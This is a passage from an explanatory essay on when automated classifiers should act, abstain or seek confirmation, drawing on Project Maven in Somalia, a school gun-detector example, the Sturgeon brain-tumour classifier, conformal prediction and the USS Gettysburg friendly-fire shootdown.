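The military record is even thinner. Project Maven's models label objects in footage from drones and other sensors. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the project's best-known product, the Maven Smart System, is a separate platform that combines these labels with other intelligence and lets people check them. A model's accuracy figure therefore does not measure the accuracy of the strikes that follow.

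Besides the figures for Afghanistan and the Philippines, there are two other sets of accuracy figures. Nordot repeats one that Bloomberg published in 2024: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. The other comes from Manson's book, which claims that the first models detected fewer than 30% of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10%. Neither set comes with a published test set, and neither describes the current system or Somalia in particular. Both also lack a false-positive rate, which is needed because a model that labelled every vehicle a tank would identify tanks 100% of the time.

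In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published an analysis of what happened after Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares Airwars' records for the two years before and after. The table uses figures from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

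| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

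Other changes could also explain the increase. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules also applied for the last nine months of the "before" period, so the comparison does not separate their effect from Maven's. Shabibi acknowledges these factors and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair, though the data could not have shown a modest improvement either. If Maven helped the military find more targets, as it was meant to, it could have increased total harm without making any single strike less accurate.

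The death counts are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, of which US forces have confirmed five. The new analysis's minimums for the two periods add up to 104, which is above that estimate's minimum of 91, so it probably includes reports that the estimate leaves out. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, though this warning concerns the 2023 data. Amnesty International, however, found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes at a time when US Africa Command said it had killed no civilians, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*.

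A list of the strikes that used Maven is still missing. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that even the number of US strikes that Maven aided remains classified. The US military has commented on at least one strike elsewhere, telling Airwars that it had no indication that anyone used AI in targeting the strike, which took place on February 2, 2024. The November article carries no response from the Pentagon. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no error rates.

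One strike that did involve Maven took place near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who later told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

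If Barakat is right, the classifier correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as hostile. A test of object detection would have counted this case as a success, so a test of a targeting system has to use the category that justifies the action, in this case hostile vehicles.

### A monitoring plan

In the school-camera example, the district should begin with a shadow run, in which the detector's alarms go to a log and a reviewer but never to the police. Over 30 school days, the camera would record 6 million sightings and about 60 false alarms. If the errors are independent, that is enough to estimate the false-positive rate to within about 25% of its true value.

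Misses need a different approach because they are so rare. At a sensitivity of 90%, the camera misses one gun per 500 school days, or one per 100 million sightings, so reviewers could check random unflagged footage for years without finding one. They should sample most heavily from sightings that scored just below the threshold, and lightly from the rest. If they check a tenth of the near-threshold sightings and find two guns, they can estimate that about 20 guns fell in that range. Whenever a gun turns up some other way, the district should trace it back through the footage. The district should also have people carry inert replicas past the camera unannounced, after making sure that no test alert can reach armed officers.

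Engineers can check for drift, a change in the conditions or the detector, by tracking the brightness and sharpness of the images, the distribution of scores and the number of alarms. The school expects about 10 false alarms in a five-day week. If it investigated whenever a week had 19 or more alarms, it would do so needlessly about once in four school years, and would have about a 60% chance of catching a doubling of the false-positive rate in the first week. It should also investigate any week with three or fewer alarms, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time and may mean that something is blocking a camera. If alarms cluster, staff should count the objects or people that set them off, rather than the alarms.

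The district should also write down a stopping rule before the system goes live, when nobody yet has a mistake to defend. Suppose it accepts an average of one false armed response a year and disconnects the detector from the police after the third in any school year. A system at that limit then has an 8% chance of being disconnected needlessly each year, while one with five times the permitted rate has an 88% chance of being disconnected. For a missile battery, a single unexplained strike on a friendly aircraft should be enough to trigger the stop.

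Software companies have a similar practice, the error budget, under which they stop releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. Hudson argues that Maven has no equally clear public requirement to slow down after grave civilian harm, such as the 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. A stopping rule for a school or a military unit should name who can order the restart, preferably someone who neither sells nor operates the system. It should also require a new test after the detector is repaired, because the old results no longer apply.

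## Letting the classifier abstain

The break-even rule offers only two choices, acting and doing nothing. A classifier can also abstain and refer the case to something else, such as a person, a second sensor or a slower test. Abstaining is attractive before an irreversible action because it keeps both choices open. How much it helps depends on how many cases the classifier refers and what happens to them next.

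### Chow's rule

In 1970 Chow worked out when a recognition system should reject a case instead of guessing, and Singh and colleagues trace research on abstention back to that result. The version for unequal losses adds referral to the break-even rule's comparison between acting, with an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_FP, and doing nothing, with one of p × L_FN. Suppose that referral has a loss of r and always settles the case correctly. It is then the best choice when r is smaller than both of the other losses, which means

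r / L_FN < p < 1 − r / L_FP

Below this range the system should do nothing, and above it the system should act.

For the school camera, with a loss of 0.02 per check, the system should refer any alarm that has between a 0.02% and 98% chance of being a gun. An average alarm has a 0.89% chance, so the system should refer it. Referring all of the roughly 101 alarms over 50 school days gives a loss of about 2, and the guns that the detector misses add 10. The total is 12, compared with 110 for responding to every alarm and 100 for responding to none. An imperfect check would make the total somewhat higher.

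The upper limit of 98% is very hard to reach because guns are so rare. Raising the probability from 1 in 10 million to 98% takes a likelihood ratio of about 490 million, so even a detector that caught every gun would need a false-positive rate below about 1 in 490 million. Demonstrating that rate would take about 1.5 billion sightings without a false alarm, or about 40 school years at one school. With these losses, the camera should in practice never send armed officers without a check.

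That conclusion weakens if the check takes time. Suppose the delay adds a loss of 10 when there is a gun. Referral then has an expected loss of 0.02 + 10p, and the upper limit for referral falls from 98% to about 9%, while the lower limit barely moves. An ordinary alarm still falls within the range, but an alarm from a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 2 million could justify sending officers at once.

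The lower limit corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2,000, compared with 100,000 for the break-even rule. The school could therefore lower the detector's threshold and check many sightings it would otherwise ignore, provided somebody has time.

### Tumour classification during brain surgery

A surgeon removing a brain tumour has to decide how much tissue to take out. Taking too much can cause permanent neurological damage. According to a statement by the neurosurgeon Eelco Hoving, published by Physics World, surgeons sometimes leave a small remnant to avoid this, but an aggressive tumour may then require a second operation.

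The best choice depends on the type of tumour. Doctors consider diffuse midline gliomas with a certain histone mutation incurable, so the surgeon mainly aims to obtain tissue for diagnosis and preserve the patient's quality of life. But for one type of ependymoma, removing the whole tumour improves the prognosis. Surgeons often do not know the exact type when they start. They rely on scans and on a pathologist who examines a frozen slice of tissue during the operation, and the pathologist's result is sometimes inconclusive or wrong.

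*Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery* (Vermeulen, Pagès-Gallego and colleagues, 2023) describes Sturgeon, a neural network that can identify a tumour's type within 90 minutes of receiving tissue. It uses DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks that differs between tumour types. The standard laboratory test for these marks takes days. A nanopore sequencer, which reads DNA strands as they pass through tiny pores, produces data immediately, but in the time available it covers only about 0.5% to 4% of the sites in the standard test. To prepare the network for such sparse data, the researchers trained it on 36.8 million simulated sequencing runs generated from 2,801 complete profiles.

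Sturgeon gives each of 91 classes a calibrated score and names a tumour type only if its score is at least 0.95. Under Chow's rule, this cut-off is optimal if a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as no diagnosis. A cut-off of 0.8 would be optimal if a wrong diagnosis were five times as bad.

The researchers ran Sturgeon during 25 operations at two Dutch hospitals, 20 on children and 5 on adults. It was right in 18 cases, wrong in none and undecided in 7. Four of the undecided samples contained too little tumour, one came from a tumour class missing from the training data, and the researchers described the other two as exotic. The lack of errors is encouraging, but with only 18 decided cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among such cases is still about 15%.

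When Sturgeon gives no answer, the patient gets the usual care. The surgeon still has the scans and the opinion of a pathologist, who examines part of the tissue under a microscope while the rest is sequenced. Longer sequencing can resolve some undecided cases. In simulated runs based on children's tumours with a clear laboratory diagnosis, the share that Sturgeon correctly identified at the 0.95 cut-off rose from 86% after 25 minutes of sequencing to 91% after 50. But longer sequencing did not solve the problem of samples that contained little tumour.

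The classifier's answer does not always change what surgeons do. In *Intraoperative DNA methylation classification of brain tumors impacts neurosurgical strategy* (Djirackor, 2021), an earlier system's results would have supported a different surgical plan in 12 of 20 patients. *How ‘Sturgeon’ guides the surgeon in pediatric neuro-oncology* (Sie, Eelkman Rooda and colleagues) has since evaluated Sturgeon in children's operations, where it mostly supported the existing plan but sometimes led to a meaningful change. Its use was associated with fewer repeat operations, though other changes in care or differences between patients could also explain this.

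In *ROBIN*, Deacon, Cahyani and colleagues (2025) tested Sturgeon alongside two other classifiers on tissue from 50 operations. After 24 hours of sequencing, the combined system had classified 45 of the 50 tumours correctly. No operation can wait 24 hours, so a surgeon would face a different error rate. The results did not guide anyone's care. The main causes of error were tumour types missing from the training data and samples with little tumour DNA. The same two problems had led Sturgeon to abstain in the Dutch operations.

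### Coverage and the error rate on decided cases

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) defines selective risk as the average loss on those cases, which is the error rate if all errors count equally. A stricter cut-off never raises coverage, and it usually lowers the error rate on decided cases. The table shows this for two of the data sets on which Vermeulen and colleagues tested Sturgeon.

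| Data | Cut-off | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Coverage | Error rate on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 415 public sequencing runs | None | 383 | 32 | 0 | 100% | 7.7% |
| 415 public sequencing runs | 0.95 | 252 | 8 | 155 | 63% | 3.1% |
| Simulated runs, children's tumours, 50 minutes | 0.8 | 97.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98% | 1.3% |
| Simulated runs, children's tumours, 50 minutes | 0.95 | 90.8% | 0.5% | 8.7% | 91% | 0.5% |

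In the public runs, the 0.95 cut-off prevented 24 wrong answers and withheld 131 right ones. It is worth using if a wrong diagnosis is more than about 6.5 times as bad as no diagnosis (155 / 24). If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad, for example, this cut-off is better than none, but a lower one would probably be better.

Four of the eight confident errors came from a single tumour sample that the laboratory had sequenced more than once, so the errors were not all independent. Repeating the same test on a difficult case may therefore produce the same confident mistake.

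A vendor can make the error rate on decided cases look low by having the classifier decide only the easiest ones, so a buyer should also ask for the coverage. For the school camera, both figures need a breakdown by true class, because a camera that always answered "no gun" would look almost perfect on both.

A classifier can sometimes give a less specific answer instead of none. MethyLYZR, another classifier for use during surgery, was trained on 91 tumour classes that its developers later condensed into 44 clinically relevant groups, and most of its errors stayed within related families, according to *Neurooncology* (2026). A broader answer is enough if every tumour in the group needs the same surgery, but that is not guaranteed. Two tumours caused most of Sturgeon's confident errors in the simulated runs. One was a glioblastoma that Sturgeon mistook for the type with the histone mutation.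 Vermeulen and colleagues place both types in one family, but the mutation can be a reason to operate less aggressively.

The right cut-off also depends on who or what uses the result. Vermeulen and colleagues suggest that a cut-off of 0.95 may be unnecessarily strict when a pathologist weighs the result against other evidence. In *Brain tumor classification from FFPE samples using nanopore methylation sequencing*, a score above 0.95 counts as a confident diagnosis, while a score between 0.80 and 0.95 counts as a likely one that may need more sequencing. A system that acts automatically can't use a "likely" answer in this way and should refer those cases for review.

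### Ways to choose which cases to refer

The simplest method is to have the classifier abstain when its confidence, the probability it assigns to the most probable label, falls below a cut-off. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested this with six language models on scientific claims and questions. Overall accuracy differed only modestly between the models, but abstaining on low-confidence answers substantially reduced errors while still leaving a moderate share of cases answered.

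A single cut-off follows Chow's rule only if both errors are equally bad. In the school they are not, so the designer needs separate limits for the two labels. Letting the camera decide whenever it is at least 98% confident would get the upper limit right but the lower limit badly wrong. The camera would dismiss a sighting with a 0.89% chance of being a gun, because that sighting has a 99.11% chance of being harmless.

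Another method is to train a second model, a selector, to predict when the classifier's answer is unreliable. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) did this for a classifier that judged from video whether two lipid vesicles, tiny bubbles used as simple models of cells, were still joined by a thin neck that the camera might not show. The system measures how well each of two explanations, "connected" and "disconnected", predicts the next frame. If neither does clearly better, the evidence may be insufficient. The researchers trained the selector on simulated videos in which they had labelled the ambiguous cases.

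On ten simulated data sets, the difference between the two explanations worked about as well as a standard group of classifiers, with error rates of 3.80% and 3.82% at 80% coverage. When the researchers trained the selectors with the same ambiguity labels, the error rates were nearly identical, but the share of abstentions that fell on truly ambiguous videos was 28.3 percentage points higher with the competing explanations. This matters if a referral triggers a better recording, which helps with a hidden neck but not with an ordinary classifier mistake.

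In a trial on 11 real cases, the system decided eight, all correctly, and abstained on the only disconnected pair, which the classifier would have gotten wrong. Eight cases are far too few to establish a low error rate. A further difficulty is that a gun camera's selector would need many examples of the detector's mistakes, including missed guns.

Confidence cut-offs and selectors can both fail on inputs unlike any in the training data. A classifier usually divides its probability among the labels it was trained on, so one label can score highly even if none fits. A detector of unfamiliar inputs checks whether a case resembles the training data, for instance by measuring its distance from the training examples in the network's internal representation. The system then abstains on unfamiliar cases regardless of their score.

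Evidence on brain tumours shows why a separate detector is useful. Vermeulen and colleagues found that tumour classes missing from the training data usually received low scores, and that mixing healthy tissue into simulated samples caused more abstentions but few wrong diagnoses. But Mosa, Alanany and colleagues (2025) found that two methylation classifiers occasionally gave high-confidence tumour labels to non-tumour tissue. Raising the cut-off might not catch these errors, because their scores are already high.

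Adding classes makes fewer inputs unfamiliar. MNP-Flex, a newer methylation classifier, covers 184 classes, according to *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas*. But no list of classes will cover everything, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs also makes mistakes. It may flag a harmless new school uniform and miss a gun that has unusual markings but is photographed from a familiar angle.

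### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a set of labelled cases to control how often the system excludes the true label. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training. This is the calibration set.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true label from 1. A high result means that the classifier considered the truth unlikely.
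3. Choose an error allowance α, sort the results from low to high, and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, keep every label for which 1 minus its probability is at most q.

If exactly one label remains, the system follows it. The system abstains if both labels remain, because the evidence does not separate them, or if neither remains, because the case is unusual.

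With 99 calibration cases and an allowance of 10%, q is the 90th lowest result. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The procedure keeps the true label whenever that result is among the lowest 90, which happens at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but a bad classifier will leave many cases undecided.

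The 90% is an average over all cases, so it does not apply to each individual case or limit the error rate on the cases the system decides. Suppose the system keeps both labels for 80% of cases. Those sets always contain the truth, so the permitted errors, which are 10% of all cases, could all fall in the remaining 20%, and half of the system's decisions could be wrong. A designer who needs a limit on wrong decisions has to measure them separately, on new data.

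An average over all cases can also hide near-total failure on the rare class. Singh and colleagues measured this in July 2026 on 15 data sets of tabular records, including card fraud, mammography and truck breakdowns. They combined seven types of classifier with three calibration settings and ran each combination ten times on each data set, for 3,150 runs. With a target of 90%, the basic procedure kept the true label for only 30.5% of rare-class cases on average. For one kind of truck failure, the figure was below 1% with some classifiers.

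The remedy is to calculate a separate q for each class, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. It raised the average for the rare class to 92.2% but left 38.3% of all cases undecided. A more cautious version reached 97.7% and left 71.9% undecided.

The benchmark's evidence that abstaining reduces losses is weaker. With losses of 10 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, the paper reports an average loss per case of 0.313 for the cautious version and 0.510 for a threshold tuned to the losses. But its summary table lists 0.021 and 0.340 for the same two methods. Reviewing 71.9% of cases at 0.5 each would alone add 0.36 to the average loss, so the 0.021 figure appears to leave out the reviews. Including them gives about 0.38, which is worse than the simple threshold. On the table's figures, abstaining beats the simple threshold only if the loss per review is below about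 0.44, less than half that of a false alarm.

For the school camera, one allowance for both classes would not work. An allowance of 10% would let the procedure exclude the label "no gun" for up to 20,000 harmless sightings a day. The designer could set a much smaller allowance for harmless sightings, because the camera records plenty of them, but it records few guns. Keeping the label "gun" for 99% of guns requires at least 99 guns in the calibration set, which would take more than 27 school years to collect. Staged recordings would be quicker to make, but the guarantee would then cover real guns only if people carry them much as the actors did.

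### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails when the cases in use differ from the calibration set. If a classifier keeps the true label for 92% of daylight sightings and 52% of dusk sightings, its average falls from the guaranteed 90% to 80% when a change of season raises the share of sightings at dusk from 5% to 30%.

Singh and colleagues recommend methods that keep adjusting q as new results arrive. These methods need reasonably prompt feedback on whether past answers were right. A bank learns about most fraudulent payments when customers complain, but a school rarely learns about a gun that its camera missed. An adaptive method at a school would therefore adjust quickly to false alarms and hardly at all to misses.

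### Who gets no answer

A classifier seldom abstains equally often on all kinds of cases. Vermeulen and colleagues tested Sturgeon on 26 childhood tumours that the standard laboratory classifier could not identify confidently. It usually reached the right diagnosis for 11 and mostly gave no clear answer for the rest. Some belonged to classes missing from the training data, and some occurred in children with inherited mutations. The patients whose tumours are hardest to diagnose are therefore the least likely to benefit from the system.

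A stricter cut-off can also create differences between groups, as happened with misses at the highest threshold in the British police software. The effect of a non-answer on someone depends on what happens next. A patient may lose useful information, while a student may face more bag searches if a camera refers them more often. The designer should report coverage, errors and the consequences of referral for each group.

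### Queues

A referral helps only if someone deals with it in time. If the school's camera abstained on 71.9% of sightings, as the cautious method did in the benchmark, it would refer almost 144,000 sightings a day.

Waits grow long well before referrals reach the reviewer's capacity. Singh and colleagues use a standard queueing model, in which cases arrive at random and review times vary. If a review takes two minutes on average, one reviewer can handle at most 30 an hour. With 24 referrals an hour, the average wait before a review starts is 8 minutes. With 27 it is 18 minutes, and above 30 the queue keeps growing. At 27 referrals an hour, a second reviewer would cut the average wait to about 30 seconds. A school that wants an answer within a minute therefore has to pay for reviewers who are idle much of the time.

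Singh and colleagues suggest increasing the error allowance when reviewers are overloaded, so that the system abstains less. The permitted error rate then depends on staffing and rises at the busiest times. A safer first step is to reorder the queue. Reviewers should see a sighting with a 1% chance of being a gun before one with a 0.03% chance, because checking it prevents far more expected loss. If the queue is still too long, the designer should raise the minimum probability for referral and state how many guns the school will miss as a result.

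### When nobody answers

When the classifier abstains, some default still applies while the case waits for review. In the brain operations, the surgeon has a reasonable alternative. A camera that sends police automatically when no reviewer responds has a more dangerous default. If reviewers answer 90% of the school's alarms in time, this default still sends armed officers to the school on about ten false alarms every 50 school days, even though the classifier abstained each time.

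Changing the default to no response avoids those ten incidents but leaves a tenth of the detected guns unanswered. At the school's base rate, the two defaults have similar expected losses because the probability that an alarm is real is close to the break-even point. The expected loss from referral is r plus the chance of no answer times the expected loss from the default. Referral is the wrong choice if that total is higher than the expected loss from acting immediately or from doing nothing.

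Horowitz and Lee (2025), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, state a similar condition for cases in which the data cannot determine which label is right. Their criterion is regret, the extra loss compared with the best decision in hindsight. By this criterion, abstaining is optimal only if it is available and its worst-case regret is no larger than that of either label. An ICD facing possible ventricular fibrillation can take a few more seconds to check the rhythm, but then it must either deliver a shock or withhold one. If it has no time to get more information, abstaining means doing whichever of the two the designer has made the default.

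## Confirming with a second sensor, a second test or a delay

Chow's rule assumes that a referral always settles the case correctly, but real checks make mistakes. In the school-camera example, the second check rejects 5% of real guns and passes 5% of false alarms. Such a check can still be well worth making, though how much it helps depends mainly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the classifier.

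### When an imperfect check is worth making

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, derives two probabilities of disease that determine when a doctor should order another test before treating a patient. If the patient's probability of disease is below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the higher one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. If it is between the two, the doctor should test and follow the result.

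The same reasoning works at any gate. Let s₂ be the share of positive cases that pass the check, f₂ the share of negative cases that pass it, and r the loss from making it. Acting now and doing nothing have the same expected losses as in the break-even rule. Checking, and acting only if the case passes, has an expected loss of

r + (1 − p) × f₂ × L_FP + p × (1 − s₂) × L_FN

Setting this equal to the loss from doing nothing, and then to the loss from acting, gives the two thresholds:

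testing threshold = (r + f₂ × L_FP) / (s₂ × L_FN + f₂ × L_FP)

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f₂) × L_FP − r) / ((1 − f₂) × L_FP + (1 − s₂) × L_FN)

For the school, the imperfect check is worth making when the probability of a gun is between 0.07% and 15.6%. A perfect check would be worth making between 0.02% and 98%. The imperfect check's range is much narrower because it misses one real gun in 20, at a loss of 100 each time.

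An average alarm has a 0.89% chance of being a gun, which is well inside the range. The expected loss is 0.99 for sending officers at once, 0.89 for ignoring the alarm and 0.11 for checking. The loss from checking is made up of 0.02 for the check itself, 0.05 for false responses and 0.04 for guns that the check rejects.

If the check confirms the alarm, the probability of a gun rises from 0.89% to about 15%, and officers should respond. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 0.05%, and they should not. A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. In a school where guns were 20 times rarer, confirmation would raise the probability to only 0.85%, which is below the break-even point of 0.99%, so staff would ignore the alarm whatever the result.

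### When the check shares the classifier's weakness

The 5% in this calculation is the share of the detector's false alarms that pass the check. It may be far higher than the check's error rate on ordinary sightings. Suppose the check is a second image model, trained on similar photographs, that would flag 1 ordinary sighting in 100,000. If its errors were independent of the detector's, it would pass only 1 in 100,000 of the detector's false alarms. But because the two models were trained on similar photographs, if the detector mistakes a tripod for a rifle, the second model may well make the same mistake.

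If the second model passes 50% of the false alarms, a passed check raises the probability of a gun from 0.89% to only about 1.7%. Checking then has an expected loss of 0.56, which is still better than ignoring the alarm, and 1.7% is above the break-even point, so the school should use the check if it has nothing better. But officers would make about 50 false armed responses in 50 school days, instead of the five expected at a 5% pass rate. A school that had assumed the 5% rate would also tell those officers that the chance of a gun was nine times the true figure.

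This is a common-cause error, in which one condition makes the classifier and its check fail on the same case. A pass rate of 50% could arise because 47% of the false alarms come from objects that every model of this type mistakes for guns, while the check passes 5% of the rest. Adding more models of the same type would then help very little, because the probability of a gun could not rise above about 1.9% even if an alarm passed a hundred of them. A metal detector would do better with plastic replicas, though not with metal tripods.

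*Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty* (Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, 2023) names three sources of dependence between classifiers. The environment can make a case hard for all of them, developers may train them on the same data, and they may share components or algorithms.

Studies of language models and forecasts suggest that shared errors are common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The vote may have done worse than the best model partly because weaker models outvoted it, so the 87% is more direct evidence of shared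 errors.

In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining forecasts of infectious disease reduced the error by 34% relative to a baseline, barely more than the best single model did. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the reduction would have been 97%.

A second model can be useful even if it shares some of the first one's errors. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between which problems they got right. But buying the second model from another company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software written and tested by AI, notes that vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. It also cites evidence that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. None of this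 measures how often two gun detectors make the same mistake, so a school has to measure that itself.

### Measuring the dependence

The most direct way to estimate how often false alarms pass the check is to run it on the detector's own false alarms, such as the 60 or so from the school's shadow run. If three pass, the estimated pass rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. At a pass rate of 14%, a passed check would raise the probability of a gun to about 6%, compared with 15% at a pass rate of 5%.

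The designer needs to know how often the check is also wrong when the gun detector is wrong, and a single correlation between the two models can hide that rate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between cases in which every model is wrong and cases in which at least one is. When all the models are wrong but give different answers, their disagreement reveals the failure. A gun detector and its check have only two possible answers, so they always agree when both are wrong, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

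Misses shared by the detector and the check are fairly harmless if the system acts only when both report a gun. The check is then used only on guns that the detector has found. A gun hidden under a coat may escape both, but the system would have missed it without the check. Shared misses matter much more if the system acts when either device raises an alarm, because the second device is there to find guns that the first one missed.

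Abdelzaher and colleagues study this either-or design for vehicles that have to detect hazards ahead. They record the false alarms and misses of every combination of classifiers on representative data, instead of multiplying individual error rates. With 12 classifiers there are 4,096 combinations, which a laptop can handle. Collecting enough data is harder, since misses by several classifiers at once may be very rare.

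### Repeated looks and voting

After one passed check, the probability of a gun is 14.6%, slightly below the test-treatment threshold of 15.6%. A second independent check would therefore be worth making if it took no time. A designer can decide in advance how to combine several checks.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this during the Second World War, now known as the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios so far. With α for the accepted share of negative cases that lead to action, and β for the accepted share of positive cases that the test dismisses, the rule is:

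- act if the product reaches (1 − β) / α
- dismiss the case if it falls to β / (1 − α)
- otherwise, make another observation

If the observations are independent, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. In the school, each passed check multiplies the odds of a gun by 19 and each failed check divides them by 19. With α and β both at about 0.28%, the limits are 361 and 1/361, so staff would keep checking until there were two more passes than fails or two more fails than passes.

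The table compares this rule with simpler ones, assuming that the checks are independent and that staff stop checking as soon as the outcome is certain. The total loss covers 50 school days and includes a loss of 10 from guns that the detector itself misses.

| Rule for sending officers | False alarms that lead to a response | Detected guns dismissed | Average checks per alarm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
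| One check passes | 5% | 5% | 1.0 | 21.5 |
| Both of two checks pass | 0.25% | 9.75% | 1.1 | 21.2 |
| Either of two checks passes | 9.75% | 0.25% | 1.9 | 23.9 |
| Two out of three checks pass | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.1 | 15.6 |
| Passes lead by two (Wald) | 0.28% | 0.28% | 2.2 | 15.0 |

Requiring both checks to confirm a gun almost eliminates false responses, but it dismisses nearly twice as many guns as a single check, so it hardly reduces the total loss. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error. Wald's rule is slightly better, but about one alarm in ten needs four or more checks, so a school would have to limit the number of checks.

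Two-out-of-three voting is worth the trouble only if the three checks fail for different reasons, because most of the improvement disappears if they share a weakness. If 47% of false alarms get past every check, officers still respond to about 48 false alarms in 50 days with voting, compared with 50 with a single check.

Checking again with the same camera helps mainly with brief faults, such as glare or a blurred frame. The error rate also depends on when the software stops checking. If it continues until one frame passes, and each frame has an independent 5% chance of passing by mistake, 64% of false alarms will pass within 20 frames.

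Voting among three sensors also helps when one breaks. A system that needs two sensors to agree, and has only two, can no longer act if one fails, unless it is programmed to treat the missing answer as a yes. A system with three can continue by requiring the remaining two to agree, but it has to detect that the third has failed.

### USS Gettysburg and the check that was not working

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet moments after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship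 cruise missile, like those that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired at the strike group.

Many of the ship's ways of recognising a friendly aircraft were unreliable that night. Its friend-or-foe system had been failing intermittently and sometimes showed stale data. This kind of safeguard had also performed poorly for Patriot in 2003. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share positions, had degraded noticeably over the preceding weeks. Marine Corps Times reported that it was down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had radar problems.

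The operators did not know the friend-or-foe system was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and saw them on its screens as unknown contacts. Others on the ship believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that the friend-or-foe system and Link 16 were working.

Faulty equipment was only part of the explanation. The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, including several signs that the jets were friendly. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor integrated training, backup and cohesion as contributing factors and does not mention the equipment.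 But a senior officer told The War Zone that the friend-or-foe problem affected ships across the fleet, so another cruiser with the same software might not have provided an independent check. The Navy has spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in the ships' combat system.

Silence from a friend-or-foe system is evidence of an enemy only if the system is working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working system gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft and from no enemy missiles. Silence then makes the odds that a contact is hostile 50 times higher. If there is a 10% chance that the system is broken, 11.8% of friendly aircraft will be silent, and silence multiplies the odds by only about 8.5. At a 50% chance the multiplier is about 2, and at 100% it is 1, so silence is no evidence.

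A check that returns nothing must therefore not count as confirmation. The display should distinguish "no reply" from "not working", and the system should treat silence as evidence only if it has recently received a reply from a known friendly aircraft in the same area. In a school, the system should show staff an offline camera as a missing check, which neither confirms nor cancels an alarm.

The attempt to stop the firing was also slow. Marine Corps Times reports that one crew radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The ship launched both missiles within about a minute, so even a quick order might have come too late for those two jets. But the ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet, which it did not fire on.

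### Two kinds of sensor in nuclear warning

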